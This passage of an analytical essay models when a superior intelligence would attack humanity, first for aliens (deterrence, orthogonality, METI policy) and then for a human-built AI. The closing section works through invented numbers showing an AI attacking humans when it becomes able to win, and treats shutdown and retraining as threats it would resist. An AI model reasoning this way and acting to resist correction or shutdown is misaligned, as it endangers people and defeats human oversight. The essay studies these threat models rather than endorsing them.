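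But if both tests relied on the same radio signals, they might be wrong in the same way, and the second would add little. American intelligence circulated almost a hundred reports from Curveball, but they all depended on whether one man was telling the truth.

Distance makes gathering evidence much harder. A civilisation 200 light years away could ask humans about their intentions, but it would wait 400 years for an answer and might not believe it. Asking would also reveal its existence. It could send a probe, but humans would keep advancing while the probe travelled and its report came back. The civilisation might know all this and still decide that waiting was riskier than attacking. The intelligence in the false-alarm example attacked even though it knew exactly how unreliable its test was.

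A probe already in the Solar System could judge human abilities far more accurately than an observer at a distant star. It could listen to broadcasts, follow published research for decades and check one source against another. Misjudgement therefore better explains an attack from a distant star than one by a nearby probe. But even a nearby probe could not learn from these sources what humans will invent next, because humans do not know that themselves.

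## Why greater intelligence can make the reaction harder to predict

A superior intelligence might judge humans correctly and still do something they never expected, because it can think of things they cannot.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it, according to *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes other writers with the same difficulty. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future" only a short way off.

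In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. People who play worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot always predict its moves.

People can still predict that a more advanced intelligence will win, even when they can't predict its moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player would guess the same next move for either man, because he can only pick the best move he can see. Yet he can be fairly sure that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city may have no idea which way the friend will turn at each junction, but can be confident of getting there.

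Arbital illustrates the difference by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program that moves at random. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a spectator gives each a 5 percent chance. The random program chooses its moves using the spectator's percentages. His predictions for any single move are therefore the same for both programs, but he expects Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he should raise his estimate of its chances of winning, because the move probably has a strength he missed. The same move by the random program is probably a blunder. Likewise, if a hidden probe did something that looked like a mistake, such as letting a telescope find it, humans would have reason to suspect it was deliberate.

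In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can predict a superintelligence's actions "precisely and consistently", and accepts that people may do better than chance. His proof doesn't identify which decisions will be unpredictable. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal, without being a grandmaster. Whether to attack humanity is a single yes-or-no decision, so someone far less intelligent than the entity making it could predict it correctly, and even guesses made by tossing a coin would be right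 half the time.

Yampolskiy also quotes several people who think Vinge went too far. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences were competing, he would expect economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. The speed of light, for example, limits even the most intelligent attacker.

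### Winning a war and starting one

All these predictions depend on knowing what the other party wants as well as how intelligent it is. Yudkowsky points out that he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows that Kasparov wants to win. Similarly, the passenger has to know that his friend wants to get him to his flight. If he knew only that his friend was an excellent driver, he could predict that they would arrive safely, but not where.

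Humans could be sure that a superior intelligence would win a war against them without knowing whether it would start one. A chess game starts only after both players agree to play, and a stranger in a park couldn't predict whether Kasparov would challenge him just from knowing that Kasparov would almost certainly win. Greater intelligence likewise makes an attack more likely to succeed, but it doesn't determine whether the attacker would rather destroy humanity than contain it.

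Greater intelligence may also provide more alternatives. Yampolskiy quotes a description of agents that can win by using options humans did not imagine and would not understand even if they glimpsed them. Most discussion of such options concerns new ways to defeat humans, but some might be new ways to make humans harmless. A human general who sees only two choices, bombing a laboratory or leaving it alone, is easier to predict than a mind that sees a thousand.

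A superior intelligence could also choose to be predictable. Humans cannot explain their intentions to ants, but an intelligence that understood human language could tell humans exactly which technologies it would not tolerate. If it kept quiet, humans would be uncertain partly because it wanted them to be, or didn't care whether they were.

### More intelligence in the decision rule

In the decision rule, the superior intelligence attacks when *hL* is greater than *C* + *rR*. Greater intelligence could change any of these quantities. In the original example, the expected loss from attacking (*C* + *rR*) was 3 and the loss from human harm (*L*) was 100, so the superior intelligence would attack only if the chance of human harm (*h*) were above 3 percent. If that chance is 2 percent, it leaves humans alone.

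Now suppose it becomes more intelligent and finds a better way to attack. *C* falls from 1 to 0.1, and the chance that humans retaliate, *r*, falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The expected loss from attacking is now 0.1 + 0.005 × 40 = 0.3. The threshold drops to 0.3 percent, so the superior intelligence attacks even though human behavior hasn't changed.

But the same intelligence might design better defences. If these cut *h* tenfold, to 0.2 percent, the comparison is the same as at the start and humans survive. If the superior intelligence has also accumulated ten times as much that humans could damage, *L* rises to 1,000 and humans no longer survive.

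| What greater intelligence has changed | Threshold | Chance of human harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3% | 2% | Leave humans alone |
| Easier attack | 0.3% | 2% | Attack |
| Easier attack and better defences | 0.3% | 0.2% | Leave humans alone |
| Easier attack, better defences and more to lose | 0.03% | 0.2% | Attack |

More generally, suppose that greater intelligence divides the expected loss from attacking by *a* and the chance of human harm by *b*, while *L* stays the same. The superior intelligence then attacks if

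(*a*/*b*) × *hL* > *C* + *rR*

where the other letters stand for the original values. In the example, *hL* is 2 and the right side is 3, so it attacks if *a* is more than 1.5 times *b*. If attacking has become ten times easier, humans die if better defences have cut the danger by a factor of 6, but survive if they have cut it by a factor of 7. Nobody could estimate these factors so precisely for a mind that nobody has met. An intelligence that improved its weapons before its defences might also be dangerous for a while and then become safe again.

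Better information can make a superior intelligence harder to predict even if its goals and weapons stay the same. In the earlier false-alarm example, one species in 1,000 was dangerous. An observer that couldn't tell which ones were dangerous would put *h* at 0.1 percent for every species, well below the threshold of 3 percent, and would attack none of them. Humans who knew these numbers could predict its decision with certainty. Once the observer has a test that is right 99 percent of the time, it attacks 1,098 of the 100,000 species. Humans who didn't know their own test result would know only that they had about a 1.1 percent chance of being attacked.

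### What intelligence says about goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical models and as physically possible agents.

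A chess program looks ahead, scores each position and chooses the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program will try to lose. It will search just as deeply as before, so someone who knew only how well it searches could not tell whether it was trying to win or lose.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how common they are, so nearly all advanced civilisations may still be peaceful for some other reason. But if the thesis is right, nobody can infer from an alien's intelligence alone whether it will be kind or ruthless.

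*Instrumental convergence* makes behaviour easier to predict. In Bostrom's formulation, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival and resources are the usual examples. Being destroyed would make it harder for a machine to achieve its goal, whether it wants to map every star or protect every forest.

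*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this idea precise using an agent with randomly generated goals. Suppose the agent must choose between a path that leads to one outcome and a path that lets it choose later among three others. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so we can predict, without knowing what the agent wants, that it has a 75 percent chance of taking the second path. If that path offered 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 percent.

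Orthogonality means that a superior intelligence might want almost anything, which makes its reaction hard to predict. Convergence partly offsets this, because such an intelligence would probably do certain things whatever it wanted. An essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, concludes that convergence makes a superintelligent AI "slightly more predictable" to humans.

Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. Humans might recognise metal pipes and superconducting cables and work out that the machine was moving energy around efficiently, even if they had no idea what the energy was for. If they found a probe in the Solar System, they might also recognise its telescope, its power supply and the measures it took to stay hidden. But Bracewell's friendly sentinel would need all of these as much as a berserker would, so the parts that humans could understand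 most easily would give them the least evidence of the probe's intentions.

It is also unclear whether convergence favours an attack. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher Gallow found that randomly selected desires only bias an agent's choices and do not guarantee them. One bias is towards choices that leave more options open later. Because extermination is irreversible, this bias adds to the earlier reasons for waiting, but it gives little idea of where the threat threshold would be.

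*The Veto Variable* argues that humans' ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to that AI whatever its goals are. It concedes that knowing the direction of an effect but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Similarly, in the decision rule, *L* will be greater than zero because almost any goal gives a superior intelligence something to lose, but without knowing the size of *L* we can't predict whether *hL* is large enough for the intelligence to attack.

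*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many arguments for convergence skip a step. Even if power over humans would help an agent achieve its goals, anyone predicting a catastrophe must also show that the agent would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the catastrophe to gain that power.

Three superior intelligences might be equally capable and equally keen to survive but differ in their attitudes to humans. One is indifferent to them and has a threshold of 3 percent. Another is morally reluctant to kill them, which raises its threshold to 23 percent, as in the earlier example. The third enjoys destroying other species and counts it as a gain of 5, which outweighs the expected loss of 3, so it would attack even if humans were harmless. If *h* is now 5 percent, the indifferent one attacks and the reluctant one doesn't, while the one that enjoys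 destruction would already have attacked. Convergence lets us correctly predict that all three will protect themselves, but not what they will do to humans.

### Three kinds of alien mind

Turchin acknowledges near the end of his paper that he has assumed humans could understand what aliens want and how they pursue it. He describes three ways this assumption could be wrong.

Aliens might have rational goals that are too complex for humans to follow. Turchin compares this to contemporary art, which is hard to explain to anyone who doesn't know the context. He also describes the film *Predator* as one in which aliens preserve Earth as a sanctuary but return from time to time to hunt. Someone who had seen only the preservation would probably conclude that the aliens were kind. Such aliens might start hunting humans once humans became skilled enough to be interesting prey. Human capability would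 then have triggered the hunting without frightening the aliens, who would have a reason not to kill everyone.

Another possibility is that the aliens are mad. They may have died out and left behind damaged robots that can still copy themselves. Turchin also counts as mad the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, it reasons soundly in pursuit of a strange goal, and anyone who knew that goal could predict much of what it would do. A damaged robot is a better example, because its actions may serve no goal at all. It might ignore humans for a million years and then attack because a component failed. No human achievement would have provoked the attack, and greater intelligence would not be what made the robot unpredictable.

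Finally, aliens might have familiar goals but pursue them by strange means. Turchin's main example is natural selection, which can produce complex mechanisms without planning them. He writes that "one can't negotiate with antibiotic-resistant bacteria." An alien intelligence that worked this way might protect itself against humans by making many small changes to their surroundings and repeating those that reduced the danger. It might never decide to attack, so the decision rule would not describe it well.

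Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a machine could surprise humans even if it is less competent than they are overall, because it looks for strategies where they find it hard to look. Failing to predict an alien would therefore be weak evidence that it was more intelligent than humans.

### Whether humans could analyse a rational attacker

Korhonen argues that humans can analyse the decisions of an alien civilisation. He assumes that every civilisation has some concept of risks and benefits and does not act at random. If so, humans can ask what an attacker would have to fear, even if they know little about its psychology. He uses the history of the Cold War to argue that an unprovoked attack on humanity is unlikely.

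His assumption is reasonable, since a civilisation that ignored risks would probably not last long enough to become a danger. It also supports some predictions that do not depend on exact numbers. For example, under the decision rule, a higher chance of retaliation always makes an attack less attractive if everything else stays the same. This holds whether the attacker wants to map stars or make paperclips, provided that retaliation would destroy something it values.

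Rational people can weigh the same risks and reach opposite conclusions. Korhonen writes that in 1954 a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a proposal to deliberately bring about a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. Another study from the period called those who wanted to rely on retaliation "pseudo-moralists". These people disagreed even though they were all human and most of them wanted the same country to survive. The United States did not start the war, but an alien who knew that American leaders were rational, and even knew how many bombs each side had, could not have been sure of this in advance.

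Korhonen accepts that humans cannot know much about how extraterrestrials reason. He thinks it almost equally plausible that they would consider it a sacred duty to eliminate "inferior" species, whatever the risks. Such an attacker could still be weighing risks and benefits, but giving a very high value to something that his analysis leaves out.

### Whether greater minds tend towards restraint

Some people expect more intelligent beings to be gentler, which would make their reaction easier to predict. Advanced civilisations may have developed ways of life that make violent conflict much less likely, and Korhonen considers this at least as plausible as hostility. He cites evidence that human societies have become less violent, as well as simulations in which cooperative civilisations tend to outcompete aggressive ones over time.

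The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a rule for relations between unequal minds, which Vinge paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge calls it a wonderful idea but says most of his friends don't believe it, because the benefit of following it is hard to explain. A superior intelligence that spared humans might get nothing from them in return, and its own superiors would not treat it any more kindly unless they knew what it had done.

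Another argument for restraint relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines this view as a possible source of weakness in the theory that includes the orthogonality thesis. If such truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover them and act on them. But it could also discover them and not care, just as people often do things they know are wrong. Even a mind that did care might decide to stop humans from harming others, like the protective extraterrestrials that Baum and colleagues describe.

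Human behaviour towards animals gives only limited reason to hope for restraint. Korhonen points to how humans treat dolphins and chimpanzees, although these are relatively intelligent and harmless. Humans also hunted several whale species almost to extinction and later largely stopped. By then they had found substitutes for whale oil and many had come to value whales, but they had not become much more intelligent. Knowing how intelligent humans were would not have been enough to predict either the hunting or its decline.

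### Ignorance is not a reason for optimism

Rob Bensinger and his co-authors argue in *The problem* (2025) that being unable to predict what a superintelligent AI would do does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely. They accept that nobody can currently predict the specifics of its behaviour, but they argue that most of the goals it could have would be very bad for humans, and that most of the states of the world it might try to bring about would be incompatible with human life. They compare assuming equal odds to believing that a lottery ticket has a 50 percent chance of winning because it will either win or lose.

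They are right that ignorance does not make the odds even, but it is harder to say whether the odds are as bad as they think. In a fair lottery, every ticket has the same chance, but evolution and engineers are more likely to produce some goals than others, and the orthogonality thesis does not specify how often each goal occurs. If 99 percent of possible goals would be fatal to humans, but builders were 1,000 times as likely to choose any given safe goal as any given fatal one, the chance of a fatal goal would be about 9 percent.

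The argument also applies better to a new AI than to an old probe. A machine that has been in the Solar System for a million years without dismantling Earth evidently lacks most of the goals that would make it do so immediately. It might still be waiting for humans to cross a threshold, but that covers far fewer possibilities. The lottery comparison gives some reason for optimism about aliens, since they would wipe out humans only if all five claims behind the threshold scenario held.

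## Why a superior intelligence might have no reason to attack

The threshold scenario requires a superior intelligence that would rather destroy humanity than leave it alone or contain it, but a superior intelligence may gain nothing by attacking. If it is so far ahead that humans can never hurt it, killing them will not make it safer. If humans can hurt it, they may also be able to retaliate, so it has reason to fear attacking them.

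Korhonen sets out the possibilities as a table of four outcomes. His victim could be any civilisation, but here it is humanity.

| | Humans can never be a threat | Humans can become a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | No gain in security | Humans may retaliate |
| No attack | No gain in security, but humans may cooperate | Humans may attack or cooperate |

A superior intelligence that humans can never threaten does at least as well by leaving them alone, and it saves the resources an attack would use. If humans can become a threat, attacking them and leaving them alone are both dangerous, and the better choice depends on how likely the intelligence is to suffer for attacking.

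### The chance of being punished

Korhonen assumes that an attacker escapes punishment only if four things go right. It must identify everything it needs to destroy, hit those targets hard enough, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no third party able and willing to strike the attacker. The chance of punishment is then

*P*(punished) = 1 − *P*(identified) × *P*(hit) × *P*(destroyed) × *P*(no third party)

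An attacker that is 95 percent sure of each step faces an 18.5 percent chance of punishment. If it is 90 percent sure of each, the chance is 34 percent. To get the chance below 1 percent, it would have to be about 99.75 percent sure of every step.

The attacker needs almost everything to work, while the victim needs only one weapon to get through. Korhonen expects this imbalance to last because he thinks practical limits on technology will keep any attack or defence from ever becoming completely reliable.

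Survivors are the attacker's main problem. People in distant space habitats, or on colony ships that had already left, might escape the first strike. They would know from the attack that they had a dangerous enemy, and neither side could easily monitor a peace agreement between the stars. Korhonen writes that 5,000 survivors whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year could become seven billion in just over 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years (700 would require 2 percent), but even 1,400 years is a short time for an attacker that wanted lasting safety. It could leave automated sentinels behind to kill survivors as they appeared, but that would make the attack longer and use more resources.

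Survivors would also have time to prepare. Nuclear powers keep missiles on alert because enemy missiles could arrive within minutes, and this creates a risk of accidental war. Interstellar weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, so delaying a response by a few years would hardly matter.

Even if the attack left no survivors, other civilisations might notice it and decide that the attacker was too dangerous to tolerate. Korhonen thinks these witnesses would most likely be colonies of the victim's or the attacker's own species, since independent civilisations are probably rare. The attacker's relatives would have good reason to worry, because they need the same kinds of habitat as the attacker and anyone taking revenge might not distinguish between them. An attacker could never rule out such witnesses, which is also Dam's objection to striking first in the dark forest.

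An attacker faces problems whether its target is near or far. A distant civilisation has centuries to spread out and arm itself before the weapon arrives. If civilisations are close together, there are probably many of them, so more would witness the attack. Turchin adds that destroying one of many nearby civilisations would not remove the threat from the others.

Korhonen uses nuclear strategy to estimate how much risk would deter an attacker. A study of the United States and Russia assumed that the ability to destroy any ten cities in retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. The ten largest American cities had 24.5 million inhabitants, or 7.9 percent of the country's population. Other analysts have suggested that about a million deaths and severe damage to infrastructure would be enough. From these figures, he estimates that the threat of losing 1 to 10 percent of everything it has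 would deter an attacker.

### How far to trust the estimate

Multiplying the four probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. But an attacker that knows its victim well will be better at finding targets, hitting them and keeping them destroyed. Its failures would then tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of at least one failure.

| Attacker's confidence in each step | Punishment if failures always coincide | If failures are unrelated | If failures never coincide |
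|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 34% | 40% |
| 95% | 5% | 18.5% | 20% |
| 99% | 1% | 3.9% | 4% |

The risk of being seen by others may discourage an attack. An attacker has the most recent information about its close neighbours, but having close neighbours suggests that the galaxy is crowded, which makes witnesses more likely.

The formula also assumes that every failed attack brings retaliation. Survivors might not know who attacked them, might never build a weapon that could reach the attacker, or might prefer to hide. Korhonen acknowledges that nobody can be sure survivors would be able or willing to retaliate. If only one failed attack in four led to a damaging reprisal, the 18.5 percent chance would fall below 5 percent.

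His estimate of what deters an attacker is based only on human states, and how strongly a risk deters an attacker depends on how much it has to lose. For a civilisation confined to one planet, an 18.5 percent chance of losing that planet is an expected loss of 18.5 percent, well above his range. If it had 100 equally valuable planets and risked only one, the expected loss would be less than 0.2 percent. Human leaders have also taken larger risks. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade during the Cuban Missile Crisis even though he put the odds of war high. He thought that doing nothing was dangerous too, and a superior intelligence might think the same about sparing humans.

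The decision rule includes both dangers. With a 5 percent chance of retaliation, the expected loss from attacking was 3 and the threat threshold was 3 percent. If *r* rises to 0.2, the expected loss is 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 9 and the threshold is 9 percent. If *h* rises as slowly as before, the attack comes after 160 years instead of 40. The table above gives the same two chances, 5 and 20 percent, as the extremes for an attacker that is 95 percent sure of each step, so its threshold could triple depending on whether the steps would fail together.

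Korhonen's model applies much better to an attack between stars than to one by a probe already in the Solar System. Such a probe could watch its targets closely and would not have to wait centuries for its weapons to arrive. Humans might never learn where it came from, and if its builders had died out, humans could not retaliate against them. Deterrence would work only if the probe valued its own survival or something else that humans could destroy.

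### Ways around the dilemma

The most serious gap in the dilemma is that humans might one day be able to hurt a superior intelligence that has nothing to fear from them now. Korhonen himself compares a paranoid ETI listening to Earth today to the United States between the end of the Second World War and the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. The Americans could have attacked without fear of nuclear retaliation, but only for a few years. If human retaliation did damage of only 1 instead of 40 in the decision rule, while *L*, the loss humans might one day cause, stayed at 100, the threshold would be only 1.2 percent, even with *r* at 0.2. The attacker would still have to worry about survivors and witnesses, but it would have a reason to attack before humans could do more damage.

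Humans might also build an AI as capable as the superior intelligence, which is why Turchin expects any alien machines hiding here to stop them from doing so. It is unclear how much a new AI could threaten an old civilisation, since the AI would start with one planet's resources against perhaps thousands of star systems. The threat is more serious if technology has practical limits, as Korhonen assumes, because the new AI could reach the same limits and would then be behind only in resources. But the danger would come from the AI, so the superior intelligence could protect itself by stopping that one project.

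A powerful civilisation may still have a single weak point. Baum and colleagues give the example of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, in which Earth's microbes defeat the invading Martians. The travellers in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, who move at almost the speed of light, are another example. If their vessel can accelerate only about as fast as a falling stone, it can shift its path sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year, about four times the width of Earth, so they would have little chance of dodging an obstacle they noticed late. Humans could not deter an attack by threatening a weak point they did not know about, but they might still hit it by accident. This avoids both halves of the dilemma, provided that the travellers cannot more easily take another route.

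An attack might also use almost no resources. Brin points out in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that a probe in the Solar System could steer asteroids towards Earth. If the expected loss from attacking were 0.01 instead of 3, even a 0.01 percent chance of serious human harm would justify it, so a superior intelligence would have to be extremely sure of its own safety to leave humans alone. However, an asteroid might leave survivors, and a mind that could kill everyone with almost no effort could probably disarm humanity easily too.

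Finally, the protective extraterrestrials that Baum and colleagues describe could attack humans to defend weaker civilisations, even if they were invulnerable themselves. The dilemma would not stop them, because they would have a reason to attack and nothing to fear. But as long as humans live on one planet, confining them there should be easier than killing them all, and such extraterrestrials would rather have humanity survive.

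### Milder responses

The dilemma considers only attacking humans and leaving them alone. Suppose that containing them uses up *K* in total and still leaves a chance *q* that they do serious harm. The superior intelligence prefers containment to attack if

*K* + *qL* < *C* + *rR*

With the original numbers, the right side is 3. If *K* is 1 and *q* is 1 percent, the left side is 2 and humans survive. If *q* is instead 3 percent, the left side is 4 and the superior intelligence prefers to attack.

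Guards have to stay for as long as humans do, so destroying humans seems to save more resources over time. If guarding them uses up 0.01 units a century, the total reaches 3 after 30,000 years, even if the guards never fail. But an attacker that feared survivors would save much less by killing humans, because it would still need Korhonen's sentinels to guard the Solar System.

The mildest response is to keep watching. Destroying humanity is preferable only if humans could become dangerous faster than the watcher could react. A watcher light years away might have this problem, but one in the Solar System could wait much longer.

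Disarming humans would mean destroying a laboratory, a factory or a spacecraft and leaving everyone else alone. But people can rebuild, as Iraq showed when it continued its nuclear programme in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Humans would also know that they had an enemy. A superior intelligence could avoid both problems by making experiments fail in ways that looked natural, so that physicists concluded the technology did not work. It would have reason to go further only if the dangerous knowledge was so widespread, or the equipment so easy to hide, that it could not keep up.

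It could also let humans do as they liked on Earth but stop them from leaving the Solar System. Confinement would work well against fast probes and self-replicating machines, but badly against anything that travels at the speed of light, such as the wave of destruction that a physics experiment might set off. Turchin worries about aliens who broadcast instructions for building a computer and an AI program to run on it, and humans might one day send something similar. The superior intelligence would then have to block radio signals as well as ships. If it could not, it might see destroying humanity as the only reliable way to contain the threat.

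If a superior intelligence benefited from trading with humans, it would lose those benefits by killing them. Korhonen appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party which is better at everything can still gain by leaving some work to a weaker partner. Between stars, information would be the easiest thing to trade. But trade could also make humans richer and more capable, which could speed up the power shift that the superior intelligence feared. It would have reason to destroy humans if the expected harm from their growth exceeded everything it could gain from trade.

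### The zoo hypothesis

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed that extraterrestrials know about Earth and deliberately leave it alone, much as people set aside a wildlife reserve. This *zoo hypothesis* explains the Fermi paradox without requiring aliens to be rare or hostile. Baum and colleagues describe how the aliens might hide among the asteroids, or surround Earth with a kind of planetarium that showed humans an empty universe. Turchin thinks living in such a zoo would improve humanity's chances of survival, because the aliens would probably prevent some global catastrophes, although humans might find their help morally unacceptable.

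The usual objection is that every civilisation would have to obey the rule. Suppose there are 100 civilisations nearby, each with a 1 percent chance of breaking it in any million years. The chance that all of them obey it is 37 percent over one million years, and less than one in 20,000 over ten million. Baum and colleagues note that a single extraterrestrial civilisation may contain factions with different aims, and that a change of leadership could change its policy.

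A single civilisation with a long head start could solve this problem by forcing later ones to comply. It could also protect humans from other attackers. Humans would then depend on that one civilisation for their survival, and it might decide to kill them if they endangered the other species in its care and it could not restrain them.

The zoo hypothesis could even turn into the threshold scenario. Baum and colleagues describe hidden observers who are waiting for humans to build a sustainable society. Such observers might welcome humans if they managed this before learning to travel between stars, and attack them if they did not. Until then, humans would see an empty sky whether or not the observers were prepared to attack, so they could not infer the observers' intentions from the silence.

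### The dispute over sending messages

Some radio astronomers want to send messages to other stars, a practice they call messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, or METI. In 1974 Frank Drake and Carl Sagan used the Arecibo telescope to send a simple picture made of 1,679 digits towards the star cluster M13. Brin considers this harmless because the cluster is so far away. The Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev later made several attempts that were more serious, using a large dish in Crimea.

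Korhonen considers messages a fairly low risk and interstellar probes a greater one, since a fast probe is a weapon even if its builders mean no harm. His case for messages relies on the dilemma that a neighbour only slightly ahead of humans would fear retaliation, while one that humans could never hurt would probably find them without a message and have little reason to attack. A hostile listener would also have to consider whether the message was bait. The gaps in the dilemma weaken his case, especially for a neighbour that is safe from humans now but does not expect to stay safe.

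Brin opposes sending messages without broad international consultation. He objects to a few enthusiasts taking a risk on behalf of everyone else. He does not claim that an attack is likely, and he accepts that experts might conclude that the risk is small enough to go ahead. His model for this consultation is the Asilomar process, in which geneticists met to agree on safety measures for their own research.

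Supporters of METI often reply that Earth's radio leakage has already revealed our presence. Brin cites calculations that this leakage would be hard to detect very far into space, and that even the beams of planetary radars would appear only as brief flashes to an observer watching Earth steadily. He also asks why anyone would send a message if it made no difference, but a message could make a difference without revealing anything new. Baum and colleagues mention the possibility that extraterrestrials already know about humans and are waiting for a deliberate greeting before they reply. If all the listeners were like this, a message could bring benefits without attracting any new enemies, but nobody knows whether they are.

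Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, fears that a temporary ban would become permanent. He argues that if the worst outcome is extinction, people who insist on safety will never accept any risk. Brin answers that a permanent ban is impossible, because private individuals will soon own transmitters powerful enough to reach other stars. He hopes that we will meanwhile learn much more about our neighbourhood from better telescopes.

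*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) questions whether waiting for new information can be the only basis for a ban. It sets out three policies: assume contact would be harmful and send nothing, assume it would be beneficial and send messages, or remain neutral and both search and send until one of them succeeds. The neutral policy treats searching and sending alike, but their risks differ because people can stop listening at any time but can't recall a message.

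Turchin nevertheless thinks that listening is more dangerous than sending messages. He expects humans to build a powerful AI, and so be able to defend themselves, before their messages have travelled more than a few hundred light years. A malicious signal could come from up to a billion light years away and arrive at any moment. This comparison depends on his forecast about AI and on people being careless enough to run an alien program. Baum and colleagues suggest that people who do send messages leave out details of human biology that an enemy could use to design a weapon.

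The current guidelines cover little of this. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026), researchers who confirm a detection should not reply until international consultations, held through the United Nations and similar bodies, have reached a decision. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection. According to Brin, an earlier draft protocol required consultation before such messages, but the astronomers responsible for it later removed the requirement.

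Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, reports that the SETI declaration would apply to an alien probe found in the Solar System. Michael Garrett, who chairs the committee behind the declaration, told Cooper that the committee would almost certainly advise against replying to any aliens, but its advice has no legal force. Kovdria (2026), in *The 2026 Update of the SETI Declaration from a Legal Standpoint*, notes that no universally binding rules cover the field, so anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can still send a message without asking the rest of humanity.

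## When the superior intelligence is an AI that humans built

An AI built on Earth could find humans without a radio message. It would run on their computers and would have learned from their writing, so it could judge them far better than a distant alien could. At first, humans would own its hardware, supply its electricity and be able to switch it off, and they would easily win any conflict with it.

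Power therefore shifts in the opposite direction from the alien case. The AI gains on humans, so humans are the declining side, and the declining side usually has a reason to want an early war. If the AI expected to keep growing stronger, it would do best to wait, unless it thought humans would stop it first.

### A threshold that comes down to meet humans

The earlier decision rule assumed that an attack always succeeds, which makes no sense for a young AI. Suppose instead that the AI loses *L*, everything it values, if humans shut it down or change its goals. *h* is now the chance that they do this if it leaves them alone, and *f* is the chance that an attack on them fails, which leads to the same loss. The AI attacks if

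*hL* > *C* + *fL*

With *L* at 100 and *C* at 1, the threat threshold is always one percentage point above *f*. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| Stage | Chance that an attack fails | Threat threshold | Chance that humans stop the AI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 96% | 50% | Leave humans alone |
| Middle | 10% | 11% | 20% | Attack |
| Late | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | Leave humans alone |

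Humans become less dangerous to the AI at every stage, but it attacks in the middle one because the level of danger at which it would attack has fallen faster than the danger itself. The trigger is the AI becoming able to win, rather than any human achievement.

By the late stage, humans can barely hurt the AI, and it would lose more by attacking than by leaving them alone. But if *C* fell to 0.1, as it might for a more capable AI, the threshold would drop to 0.2 percent and the AI would attack.

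An alien's attack would nearly always be preventive, but an AI's could also be preemptive. Companies routinely replace old software, and an AI might learn that it was about to be switched off.

### What it could fear from humans

The most obvious danger to an AI is shutdown. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that the law treats an AI as its owner's property, to copy, change or delete at will. An owner whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. If the AI resisted, governments would almost certainly side with the owner. The AI might therefore see everyone who would help the owner, possibly all of humanity, as an enemy, even though only the owner gains from the shutdown.

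Salib and Goldstein also count retraining as an attack. If an AI wants to map every star and its owners retrain it to design medicines, the stars go unmapped, just as if they had switched it off. But an AI that wanted only to do whatever its owners asked would have no reason to resist.

Humans could also attack the hardware. Data centres are easy targets because they are large, stay in one place and need a great deal of power. But Goldstein notes that many may be in cities, where attacking them would kill large numbers of people, and that biological and chemical weapons may not damage machines. An AI that had spread widely would be even harder to destroy. Salib and Goldstein cite an argument that stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down the internet worldwide. The more humans would lose from a shutdown, the less an AI has to fear that they would carry it out.

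The fourth danger is that people who have built one powerful AI can build a rival with different goals, which might be a match for the first. This danger could outlast the others, since an off switch would no longer be much of a threat to an AI with its own power supply and factories. Turchin gives his hidden alien machines the same motive, but it is stronger here because the humans have already built one powerful AI.

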